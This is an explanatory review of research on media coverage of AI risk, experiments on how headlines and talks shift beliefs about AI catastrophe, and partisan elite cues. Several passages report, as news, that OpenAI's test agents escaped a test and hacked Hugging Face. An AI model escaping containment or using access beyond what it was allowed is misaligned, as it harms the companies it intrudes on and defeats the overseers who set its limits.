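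About half of the 16,312 articles (50.6%) reported harms to society, mostly economic ones such as lost jobs, or deception, especially in politics. Another 32.9% covered legal and rights-related harms such as invasion of privacy and discrimination. Harms to people's thinking and mental health came to 14.2%, harmful content to 8.3%, existential risks to 7.2% and environmental harm to 1.9%. (An article could fall into several categories.)

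The existential category includes human extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI that works against human interests. Its 7.2% share amounts to about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all AI articles in the sample. The category's share was somewhat higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%), and higher in Europe and the Middle East (9.0% each) than in North America (6.7%).

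That figure leaves out some catastrophic misuse, because Allaham and colleagues filed AI that helps people build biological weapons under harmful content, alongside hate speech and sexual deepfakes. The model also put about 15% of the summaries in the hand-sorted sample into a plainly wrong category, and the researchers dropped six of their twelve categories because it handled them badly. The true share of articles about catastrophe could easily be a few points higher, but catastrophe would be the main subject only if the error were very large.

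*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, applies a different set of categories to news from six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Its sample covers the same months and comes from the same news database as the team's other study, so the two are not independent evidence, but the model matched the human coders much more closely in this one. Among the 12,385 articles that reported harms, the share on malicious actors and misuse, which includes cyberattacks and disinformation, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. The category that includes loss of control also covers ordinary unreliability, and its share was no higher than 21.4% in any country. In all six countries, then, these articles covered misuse of AI considerably more often than loss of control.

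For the United States, Allaham and colleagues also compared outlets by political leaning.

| Share of US articles on AI harms that mention | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

In the table, right-leaning outlets appear more worried about misuse, but the misuse they reported included the government making AI "woke" and removing conservative opinion from the internet. Left-leaning outlets wrote about AI that spreads extremist material and false claims of voter fraud. Very few of their articles were about terrorists and biological weapons. So when an official warns about "misuse of AI", some listeners may already have a culprit in mind, such as the government.

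In covering safety failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and loss of control. These contrasts are based on examples, and only about 460 of the nearly 8,000 American articles came from right-leaning outlets.

### Panic or promotion?

The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls news coverage of AI a panic. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she cites a June 2023 *Time* cover with the words "the end of humanity", and a British analysis from early that year in which only 13% of headlines concerned positive uses of AI. She thinks journalists quote predictions of doom without explaining who makes them. Many of these predictions come from people in effective altruism and the rationality movement, two overlapping networks whose wealthy donors have funded hundreds of organisations concerned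 with extinction from AI.

Weiss-Blatt also says that these campaigners have learned to talk about "national security" instead of extinction because it is better received. If she is right, some of the security language officials now use started with campaigners. Campaigners in Britain do want superintelligence recognised as a security threat, although they are open about their fear of it.

Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He argues in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that reporters tend to follow the industry and often take its claims at face value. His main evidence is the institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which examined eight months of reporting in six British outlets before ChatGPT's release. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to companies' products, initiatives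 or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. In Indonesia, *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* (2024) found that business supplied 55.6% of the sources in AI news and government only 16.4%. The low government share suggests that journalists don't simply follow officials everywhere.

The counts don't support "panic" as a description of AI news as a whole. Most AI articles reported no harm, and extinction and loss of control appeared in roughly one in fourteen of those that did. But an average over almost three years can hide a few weeks of panic, and Weiss-Blatt's complaint is mainly about 2023. That year, for the first time, more articles about an apocalypse touched on AI than on nuclear concerns, according to The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*.

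A topic's share of articles can also differ from its share of reading. A *Guardian* writer reported in 2023 that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases. Even if every article on existential risk drew five times as many readers as any other article on AI harms, the 7.2% of articles on that risk would account for only about 28% of the reading. That would be enough to make many people familiar with the idea of extinction from AI, but other harms would still take up most of their attention.

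Nielsen's complaint is better supported on who gets to speak; it is harder to say whether the resulting articles are uncritical. In the 27-country sample, 38% of articles about AI reported some harm. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* found 878 statements about specific risks in 2,705 Spanish press articles from the year after ChatGPT's launch, so at least two thirds of those articles contained none. An article that mentions a harm, such as job losses, can still repeat a company's claims about its product without questioning them.

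Studies of tone don't settle it either. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission and Parliament, used a program to classify the tone of 293,729 mainstream articles from around the world, from January 2022 to July 2025. Positive articles outnumbered the rest throughout, and fewer than 30% were negative. However, many of the positive headlines were about start-ups winning money or prizes, and many of the negative ones were about start-ups going bankrupt, so a negative article doesn't necessarily question what a company says.

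The tone of AI coverage varies with its subject and sources. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) describes research in which business articles about generative AI were more positive or neutral, while articles on security and regulation were more neutral or negative. In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek et al. (2026) studied 208 articles published in three leading American newspapers in the year before the generative AI boom. The tone was cautious overall but more positive in articles that gave only the views of companies selling AI.

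Both complaints can also be true of the same article. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction letter, so a reporter who put it on the front page was both being alarming and following the industry. If Kayser-Bril is right about the companies' motives, such alarm serves the industry. To find out how common such articles are, researchers would have to record who issued the warning in each alarming article. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* did part of this for the Spanish debate by sorting the voices into six groups and the risks into seven categories.

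### Does official action lead the coverage?

News coverage of AI began to rise sharply with the launch of ChatGPT. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues counted fewer than 1,000 mainstream articles a month on generative AI throughout 2022 and about twelve times as many by June 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared the six months before the launch with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites. Coverage rose tenfold, gave more prominence to experts and political leaders, and associated AI more closely with danger.

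Governments mostly took up AI dangers after the news was already covering them. Sunak met the heads of AI companies in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch. This timing makes it unlikely that official warnings started the coverage, but it doesn't prove that the coverage pushed governments to act, because ministers could try ChatGPT themselves and company heads could talk to them directly.

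Official action could still have caused surges within that wave. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues list the main topics for eleven busy months between January 2023 and October 2024. Companies' products or deals appear in all eleven months, and actions by governments or international bodies appear in five. These actions include the G7's talks on regulation in April and May 2023 and the European Parliament's position on the AI Act in June 2023. For November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit, the list includes the firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive, a new chatbot from Elon Musk's company and ChatGPT's first birthday, but not the summit. The extinction letter of May 2023 isn't a main topic in any month.

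It would be a mistake to conclude that journalists ignored the summit and the letter. The researchers searched headlines and opening lines for terms such as "generative AI" and "large language model", and the English terms did not include plain "artificial intelligence" or even "ChatGPT". An article headed "AI could wipe out humanity, experts warn" might never have entered the collection. (The Greek terms did include plain "artificial intelligence", which probably explains why Greece's hunt for undeclared swimming pools ranks among the main topics of May 2023.)

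In Brazil, officials more clearly prompted the coverage. News coverage of AI jumped on 27 and 28 February 2024 because the country's electoral court had issued rules for using AI in that year's elections. But the rules had immediate consequences for candidates, which gave reporters more to write about than a minister's warning that AI might one day escape control would.

Coverage of incidents has grown as well. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses a monitor that collects news reports of actual or possible harm from AI to track how attention shifts between themes such as cyberattacks, child safety and privacy. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk about the same monitor, reports that the number of incidents in the news is rising but their share of all AI events is stable, which suggests that other AI news is growing at a similar rate. The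 AI Incident Database (2026), which collects similar reports, recorded many deepfake scams between February and April 2026 and a cluster of incidents involving AI agents.

Companies' own announcements prompted some of the largest AI security stories of 2026. Anthropic announced its own limits on Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test. A monthly count of articles would not separate coverage prompted by the companies' announcements from coverage prompted by officials' reactions to them.

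None of these studies separates the effect of official action from that of other events at the same time. In their evidence, official action sometimes came before the coverage, as in Brazil, but more often came after it had begun or coincided with company news. To separate these effects, researchers would need daily counts of articles about AI danger from a fixed set of outlets, along with dated lists of official statements, company announcements and incidents. They would also need to record what prompted each article, because dates alone can mislead. For example, newspapers preview summits, so an article prompted by a summit can appear before it opens.

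Summits and hearings would still be useful to study, because governments usually set the dates well in advance, so the timing can't be a response to that week's headlines. Researchers could also look for company warnings that officials did not comment on. If leading outlets covered those warnings heavily anyway, journalists do not need officials to tell them that an AI danger is news.

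## What reading a warning about AI does to people's beliefs

A front-page warning about AI may not change its readers' beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by showing people headlines about AI and then asking what they thought AI might do. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total.

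In one experiment, researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone as consistent as possible. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing.

In the first experiment, 3,000 Americans rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. Hoes and Gilardi later realised this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how much it would matter. So in the second experiment, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, 4,800 Americans answered all three kinds of question. The table shows how much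 the existential headlines changed the average answer.

| Effect of existential headlines on beliefs about | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (scale 1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (scale 1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (scale 1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (scale 1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
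| Impact of immediate harm (scale 1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, three or four would probably look significant by chance.

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to a little over one in four readers moving up one point and the rest not changing. That is a modest change, but the reading took only half a minute.

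It is less clear whether the headlines made a catastrophe seem more probable. The article's main text gives an effect size for beliefs about AI's capability to cause existential harm, but not for beliefs about how likely that harm is. Dana, the bus driver from earlier, could read the five headlines, decide that AI is more powerful than she had thought, and still put the odds of disaster at 3%.

Participants rated the impact of existential harms about as high as that of immediate harms and of AI's benefits. This is odd, because few of them can have thought that the end of humanity matters no more than biased software. The scale's limit of ten may have kept them from rating existential harms higher, or they may have taken "significant" to mean something other than "bad".

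A single session with five headlines also can't show how long an effect lasts or how repetition changes it. A person who sees such a headline every month may grow more worried each time or may stop noticing. By February 2024, the participants had already lived through a year of headlines about extinction. If the people most open to the message had absorbed it by then, the experiments understate the effect of the 2023 coverage.

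### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to dispute it. Many critics of the extinction warnings, including Cheung and Kayser-Bril, make the same complaint as the editorial. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test it.

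The lower rows of the table offer little evidence that the complaint holds for ordinary readers. If it did, people who had just read about extinction should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Only one of the seven results on immediate harm is negative, a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in Study 2. That drop narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the corresponding figure in the larger Study 3 was slightly positive. In Study 1, the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm.

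*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a forum post about the complaint, accepts that attention is limited but suggests that worry about extinction could take it from matters unrelated to AI, or could also draw attention to AI's other harms. The result from Study 1 fits this suggestion.

Ratings are a fairly weak test of distraction because participants can give every harm a ten, whereas people with limited time for the news have to leave something out. A stricter test would require people to choose, for example by dividing a fixed sum of money between research on extinction and research on biased software. The first two experiments included a ranking task, but the article's main text reports only the ratings.

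Ministries, newsrooms and funding bodies could also be distracted while readers' worries stay the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The same overview treats Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Britain's AI Security Institute announced in 2025 that it would not work on bias, but the government was stressing crime and national security at the time, so talk of extinction was at most an indirect cause.

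Critics also argue that warnings of extinction make AI look powerful, which attracts investment and gives technology executives more influence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques this argument step by step. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the rush to build more AI then made people worry about extinction. It does grant that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms.

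In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments support this conclusion, which is more careful than the article's title.

### Whole articles

In an American experiment from May 2024, participants read a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered the same topics, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The researchers then asked everyone whether future advances in AI would be good or bad for those four areas and for quality of life.

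On a seven-point scale, the article about risks made these expectations 0.80 points more negative, while the one about benefits made them 0.40 points more positive. The article about risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, and the one about benefits did not change it. Readers of the risk article agreed more strongly that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI, and they had less faith in science to solve problems in general. (The published text gives identical figures, 0.24 and −0.67, for two different questions, one on whether benefits outweigh risks and one on support for developing AI. One pair may be a slip.)

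Relative to the length of the scale, an effect of 0.80 is nearly twice as large as that of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines. But the researchers asked whether AI would harm schools right after participants had read that it might, so some may simply have repeated what they had read. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so impatient people could remain in it, and the groups may not have been fully comparable.

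The article about risks covered errors, unfeeling robots and surveillance, and the researchers did not ask how likely people thought a catastrophe was. The experiment shows that reading a page of bad news about AI can worsen people's opinion of the technology, but not that it can convince them AI might kill everyone.

Shorter messages have had smaller effects. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 research note, participants read a hopeful sentence about AI and social progress, a "Pandora's box" sentence about its dangers, which mentioned the end of humanity, or neither. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the alarming one and 58% with neither. Pictures of menacing film robots did not change opinion.

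A message's emotional tone may affect beliefs and policy views differently. In an experiment on 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about existential risk from AI raised people's sense of the danger more than hopeful ones did. The hopeful messages won more support for regulation, partly because they made it seem more likely to work. Officials who want support for a new law might therefore do better to sound less frightened than the evidence justifies.

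### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard Nate Soares argue that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and took questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies continued developing it largely unimpeded.

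*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, although 54 of the 89 people who completed both surveys gave the same answer twice. Another 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The mean rose less than the median, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median moved so far because of the answer format. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares reported the midpoint of the range that contained the middle respondent. Before the talk, that range was 40–60%. Once at least half the group put the risk at 60% or more, the median moved up a whole range, to 60–80%, even though few people had to raise their estimates to 60% or more for that to happen.

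The attendees had also chosen to come, so they were probably already interested in the subject. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed with the 2023 extinction letter, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's starting estimate of 50% was also far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the researchers were not told to assume that development would go unimpeded. It's hard to say which way this selection biases the result, because people who already agree have less room to move but may also accept new arguments more quickly.

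The study also had no control group. Ideally, similar people would have answered the same questions before and after an hour-long lecture on black holes. Some of them would have changed their answers too, because a person who thinks the risk is about 60% could reasonably tick either of two boxes. Even with a control group, people who had just listened to an author for an hour might have felt they ought to answer as he would. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this problem, which the anonymous format only partly solves. They also had to leave out 40 people who answered only before the talk and 24 who answered only afterwards. If sceptics were more likely to go home early, the people who answered both times would look more persuaded than the whole audience was.

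The clearest pattern in the survey was that newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This is plausible, since the experts had probably heard the argument before. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found something similar with written material. People with a background in machine learning rated their agreement with statements about AI risk before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their views significantly.

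A long talk can address objections that a headline has no room for. If a listener thinks "we could just switch it off", an author on stage can explain why he thinks that wouldn't work. An hour also gives people time to connect the steps of the argument. At the Harvard event, people whose estimates shifted also tended to become more confident in them, which suggests they weren't just picking up the mood of the room.

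But longer discussion also exposes people to objections. AI Impacts surveyed about 570 people in four polls for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven texts (one of them a control) and then estimated the chance again. In the first poll, far more people lowered their estimates than raised them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts thinks this was because a list of counterarguments appeared under each argument. Most warnings outside an experiment also draw counterarguments eventually, so tests of warnings alone may overstate how much people's estimates rise.

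The question people are asked matters at least as much as the length of the message. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot, run by an advocate of such outreach, in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned. At Harvard, after an hour, 33% gave a higher probability than they had before. People who say they feel more concerned may not have changed their probability estimate, and participants in the pilot judged their own change in concern.

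### Why people reject the warning

The 2023 extinction letter set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey that year by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the organisation recruited another 1,101 people online and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, which published the letter.)

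| Reason for disagreeing with the letter | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was to how high the warning ranked AI among other threats. Many people accepted that AI could be dangerous but would not put it next to nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others named climate change as a higher priority. People younger than the median age were much more likely to put other problems first (43.3%) than older people (27.8%). These readers disputed the comparison that was meant to convey how serious the danger was, but Rethink Priorities notes that they might still support action on AI.

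Some who said "not yet" seemed to think that a danger needed no attention until AI could cause it. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation reliably. That was a fair description of Siri in 2023, but the argument is weaker now that AI agents have broken out of a test and into another company's computers. The shares in the table reflect views from 2023, and many people who gave those reasons may have changed their minds since.

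Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people give for their beliefs may be rationalisations. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest some causes that people would be unlikely to write down. Thinking about death makes people anxious, so they push the message away. They underestimate how fast repeated doubling adds up, which makes rapid progress in AI sound far-fetched. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

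Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public on AI risk, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to find the most effective themes. Existential risk came last in every demographic group, behind themes such as jobs and children. But a theme can fail to move people to political action and still change what they believe. Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines raised belief in AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, whereas they should have had no effect or backfired if people simply shut out messages about death. The lack of a personal connection looks like a better explanation of why existential risk came last, partly because it also predicts that a concrete case would help.

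### A warning backed by a real incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's escaped test agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Engagious, a messaging and market research firm, was testing messages about AI risk at the time and added this real incident to its script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the test audiences responded.

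In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to show their moment-to-moment reaction. Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. The July script's argument was that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

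For August, Engagious left out the three executives and told the story of the Hugging Face hack in simple terms. Most participants had never heard of the hack, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the future dangers they had dismissed as conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them. Because an AI system had already done something that nobody told it to do, the story answered several of the objections from 2023, but not the most common one, that other problems matter more.

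Engagious does not say who paid for the tests, but they seem intended to help promote safety rules. The firm calls one script "pro-safety" and the other, which promised great benefits from AI, the "opposition" script. Its stated main finding is that there is a compelling case for safety rules, and it sets out the order in which to make that case. The firm, and presumably its client, therefore has a reason to look for messages that work and to describe them favourably.

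The summary of the tests also doesn't give the number of participants or their scores, or mention a control group. NPR's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready to* (2026) covers 12 voters who took part in other focus groups that Engagious ran with a partner firm. NPR cautions that the numbers from such groups are not scientific poll results. Focus groups can suggest why people respond as they do, but not how many Americans would respond that way.

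Engagious also made several changes between the rounds, and some of the improvement may have come from them. In the August script, the firm acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have made people who were about to say so themselves less resistant. (Participants went on to mention *Terminator*, *2001* and several episodes of *Star Trek*.) It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users had not believed of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and dropped three rich executives whose opinions mattered little to conservatives. In both rounds, the firm tried to win trust by raising present-day worries such as jobs and children before catastrophe, roughly the reverse of what the distraction complaint would suggest.

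## Whether it matters that the warning comes from a government

Conservatives in the Engagious dial tests were unmoved by warnings from three rich executives, but they might have listened to a general or a Republican senator. Hardly anyone can check whether an AI system could escape human control, so people rely on the judgement of those who seem to know. An elite cue is a signal from a political leader or other prominent figure that people use in place of checking for themselves.

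### How elite cues work

People who trust a leader can adopt the leader's judgement instead of working out their own. People who distrust the leader discount the same statement, or even take it as a reason to believe the opposite. A leader's cues should matter most on subjects that people know little about, such as the odds of an AI catastrophe.

How far a warning ought to move a listener depends on how much likelier the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't:

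odds after = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning if it isn't)

Dana, the bus driver who puts the odds of disaster at 3%, hears a warning from a security agency. She thinks the agency would issue one 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't, because warning people is its job. Her estimate should rise only to 3.4%. If the warning came instead from a minister who has promoted AI for years, and she thought he would warn 30% of the time if the danger were real and 3% of the time if it weren't, her estimate should rise to about 24%, because he rarely warns without cause. If she suspects that a speaker raises alarms mainly to distract from a scandal, a warning could lower her estimate.

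People don't do this calculation in their heads, but it leads to three predictions. If leaders of both parties give the same warning, nearly everyone should become somewhat more worried, though not by much if they expected officials to say such things. If only one party's leaders give it, their supporters should worry more, while the other party's supporters should worry as much as before or less. The national average may hardly change, so a pollster who reports only that will miss the effect. A warning that goes against the speaker's known interest or party line should persuade the most people, including opponents. By the same reasoning, a denial from a president who had promoted AI all along, such as Trump's in September 2026, should give Dana little information.

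Cues can influence what people believe as well as which policies they support. PoliSciData's *Party Elites Shape Economic Perceptions More Than Citizens Do* summarises a panel study and a randomised experiment in which party leaders changed how people saw the economy. People can compare what leaders say about the economy with their own wages and grocery bills, but they have no similar experience to draw on for AI catastrophe.

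Cues may be weaker outside the laboratory, though. Experiments with invented material have often found that people adopt their party's position, but when Rasmus Skytte tested party cues in real news, most people barely changed their policy views, according to PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*.

### Whether AI has become a party issue

A party cue only works if people know where the parties stand, and for some years they had little information about the parties' positions on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of legislators and on case studies, finds broad early support for AI policy in both parties. It attributes this partly to the lack of established partisan cues.

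That may be changing. In 2024 Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies, but by May 2026 Democrats' opinion had become much worse and Republicans' had improved, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). The gap opened under a president who favours rapid AI development. Democrats may have been reacting to him, to the companies' closeness to him, or to the companies' own conduct, and the poll doesn't show which. It also measured corporate reputations, and people can dislike a company without thinking its product will end civilisation.

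Many voters have ignored a clear cue from political leaders on AI regulation. Trump, Senator Cruz and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even when the question mentioned that possibility. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, a survey of almost 6,200 people, Trump voters in Republican states were less likely to support candidates who wanted to override state AI laws, as Republican leaders in Congress had twice tried to do.

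The Institute for Family Studies also asked voters about strongly worded statements on AI. Voters agreed more with Pope Leo XIV, who said AI must be designed for the human good, and Republican senator Josh Hawley, who called AI a threat, than with the investor Marc Andreessen, who called it possibly one of the best things people have ever produced. But each man made a different claim, so voters may have preferred the speaker, the claim or both.

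Studies disagree on whether people who trust their government more are also more in favour of regulating AI. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found that they were in the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no such link across seven countries, including China, Britain and the United States. Neither result shows whether people believe a government's warnings, which is different from trusting it to write sensible rules. Someone who trusts officials completely might hear a warning and relax, assuming the officials have the problem under control.

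### Experiments that change the speaker

To separate the effect of a claim from the effect of who makes it, researchers have to vary the two independently. Mitts and Raviv (2024) did this for AI in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. They first analysed American news coverage of AI's development and the cues that elites gave the public about it. They then ran a preregistered experiment in a representative US survey, randomly varying both what a media message said and which source delivered it.

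The messages covered three themes prominent in the news over the previous year: racial bias in automated decisions, automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models. Mitts and Raviv measured support for policies to regulate AI, using attitude questions and tasks closer to real behaviour. This design can show whether the same message wins more support for regulation when it comes from one source than when it comes from another. We can't tell from it whether people think catastrophe is more likely when an official warns of it, because none of the themes was catastrophe and the outcome measured was support for policies.

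Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, used a similar design on 2,142 Americans. Participants read a message from either a scientist or a journalist saying that AI was good or bad for the environment, or read no message. They then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100. The negative message lowered ratings by 30.4 points when it came from a journalist and by 28.4 when it came from a scientist. The source made a detectable difference to only one outcome: whether people wanted a fridge with AI in it.

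This result is only weak evidence against the idea that the speaker matters, because the test compared two similar speakers. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on scientific authority, and neither speaker belonged to a political party. The public sees much less difference between a scientist and a journalist than between a Republican president and a Democratic one.

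Political statements without a party label can also change minds. In late 2024 Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy statements about how AI and automation would affect the economy. They presented the statements as fictitious so that nobody would attribute them to a real leader. A gloomy statement increased support for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and a cheerful one reduced it by 2.6. Optimists responded more to the gloomy statement and pessimists more to the cheerful one, so the statements tended to bring opinions closer together. This is roughly what cue theory predicts when nobody knows which party is speaking. But the study did not test the same statements under a party's name, and it asked about jobs rather than security.

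### The same threat from Trump and from Biden

The closest test of an official threat message concerns China. In September 2023 researchers recruited 3,335 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Three groups read that, according to intelligence reports, the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the Cold War. The text mentioned China's military build-up, its theft of information and its subsidies. All three groups read the same message, but it was attributed to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. A fourth group read nothing.

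All three versions raised support for tougher policies, such as more military spending and less trade with China. The estimated effect was positive for all 24 combinations of the three sources, two parties and four policies. Republicans who heard the warning from Biden became more hawkish, as did Democrats who heard it from Trump. One strong Democrat wrote that they trusted little from the Trump administration but found this report credible.

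The researchers thought Biden might be especially persuasive, because voters regard Democrats as less hawkish, but the source made little difference. Trump's version may have widened the gap between the parties on military spending, though the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Biden's version narrowed the gap on scientific exchange with China. Neither result gives much support to the prediction that speakers are more persuasive when they go against their party line.

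Participants wanted to be tougher on China, but they did not come to see it as significantly more of a threat. An official warning can apparently change what people want done without changing how dangerous they think the world is. If AI warnings work the same way, a rise in support for AI regulation after a minister's speech would be weak evidence that the speech made anyone expect a catastrophe.

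In a similar experiment in 2019, a warning about China from the Trump administration pushed the parties further apart. The later researchers say the results differed because both parties had accepted by 2023 that China was a threat, so even a warning from the other side repeated what people already believed. This explanation is sensible, though the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. It implies that officials should find it easiest to unite the public behind a warning once the parties have stopped arguing about the threat. The parties were still arguing about AI in autumn 2026.

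### What terrorism alerts did to fear

None of these experiments shows how long the effect of a warning lasts. The best record of a government repeatedly warning its public comes from the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In March 2002 President George W. Bush created a colour-coded scale of terrorist threat. According to the Transparency Policy Project, officials had raised the level from yellow to orange and lowered it again seven times by early 2006. The project judges most of the warnings too vague to act on.

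Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, happened to have surveys under way during six of the warnings, so they could compare people interviewed up to the day of a warning with people interviewed in the six days after it. Concern about an attack in the next three months rose significantly after five of the six warnings. When they pooled the results, leaving out the warning that accompanied the invasion of Iraq, the share of people who were somewhat or very concerned rose by about five percentage points. It had returned to its earlier level by the seventh day.

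Two of the largest increases followed warnings that came when concern was low and no obvious event had prompted them. So the public still responded to warnings, even after several false alarms. But some of the comparisons rest on few interviews, and most of the surveys covered only Michigan.

Nacos, Bloch-Elkon and Shapiro (2007), in *Post-9/11 Terrorism Threats, News Coverage, and Public Perceptions in the United States*, looked at how likely people thought an attack was, which is closer to the question that matters for AI. They counted officials' warnings and evening television reports from October 2001 to December 2004 and compared them with monthly polls. The more often officials warned, the larger the share of people who thought an attack was very likely within a few months (r = 0.73). Each extra warning in a month was associated with an increase of almost three percentage points in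 that share. In February 2003, when officials issued five warnings, the share rose from 14% to 29%.

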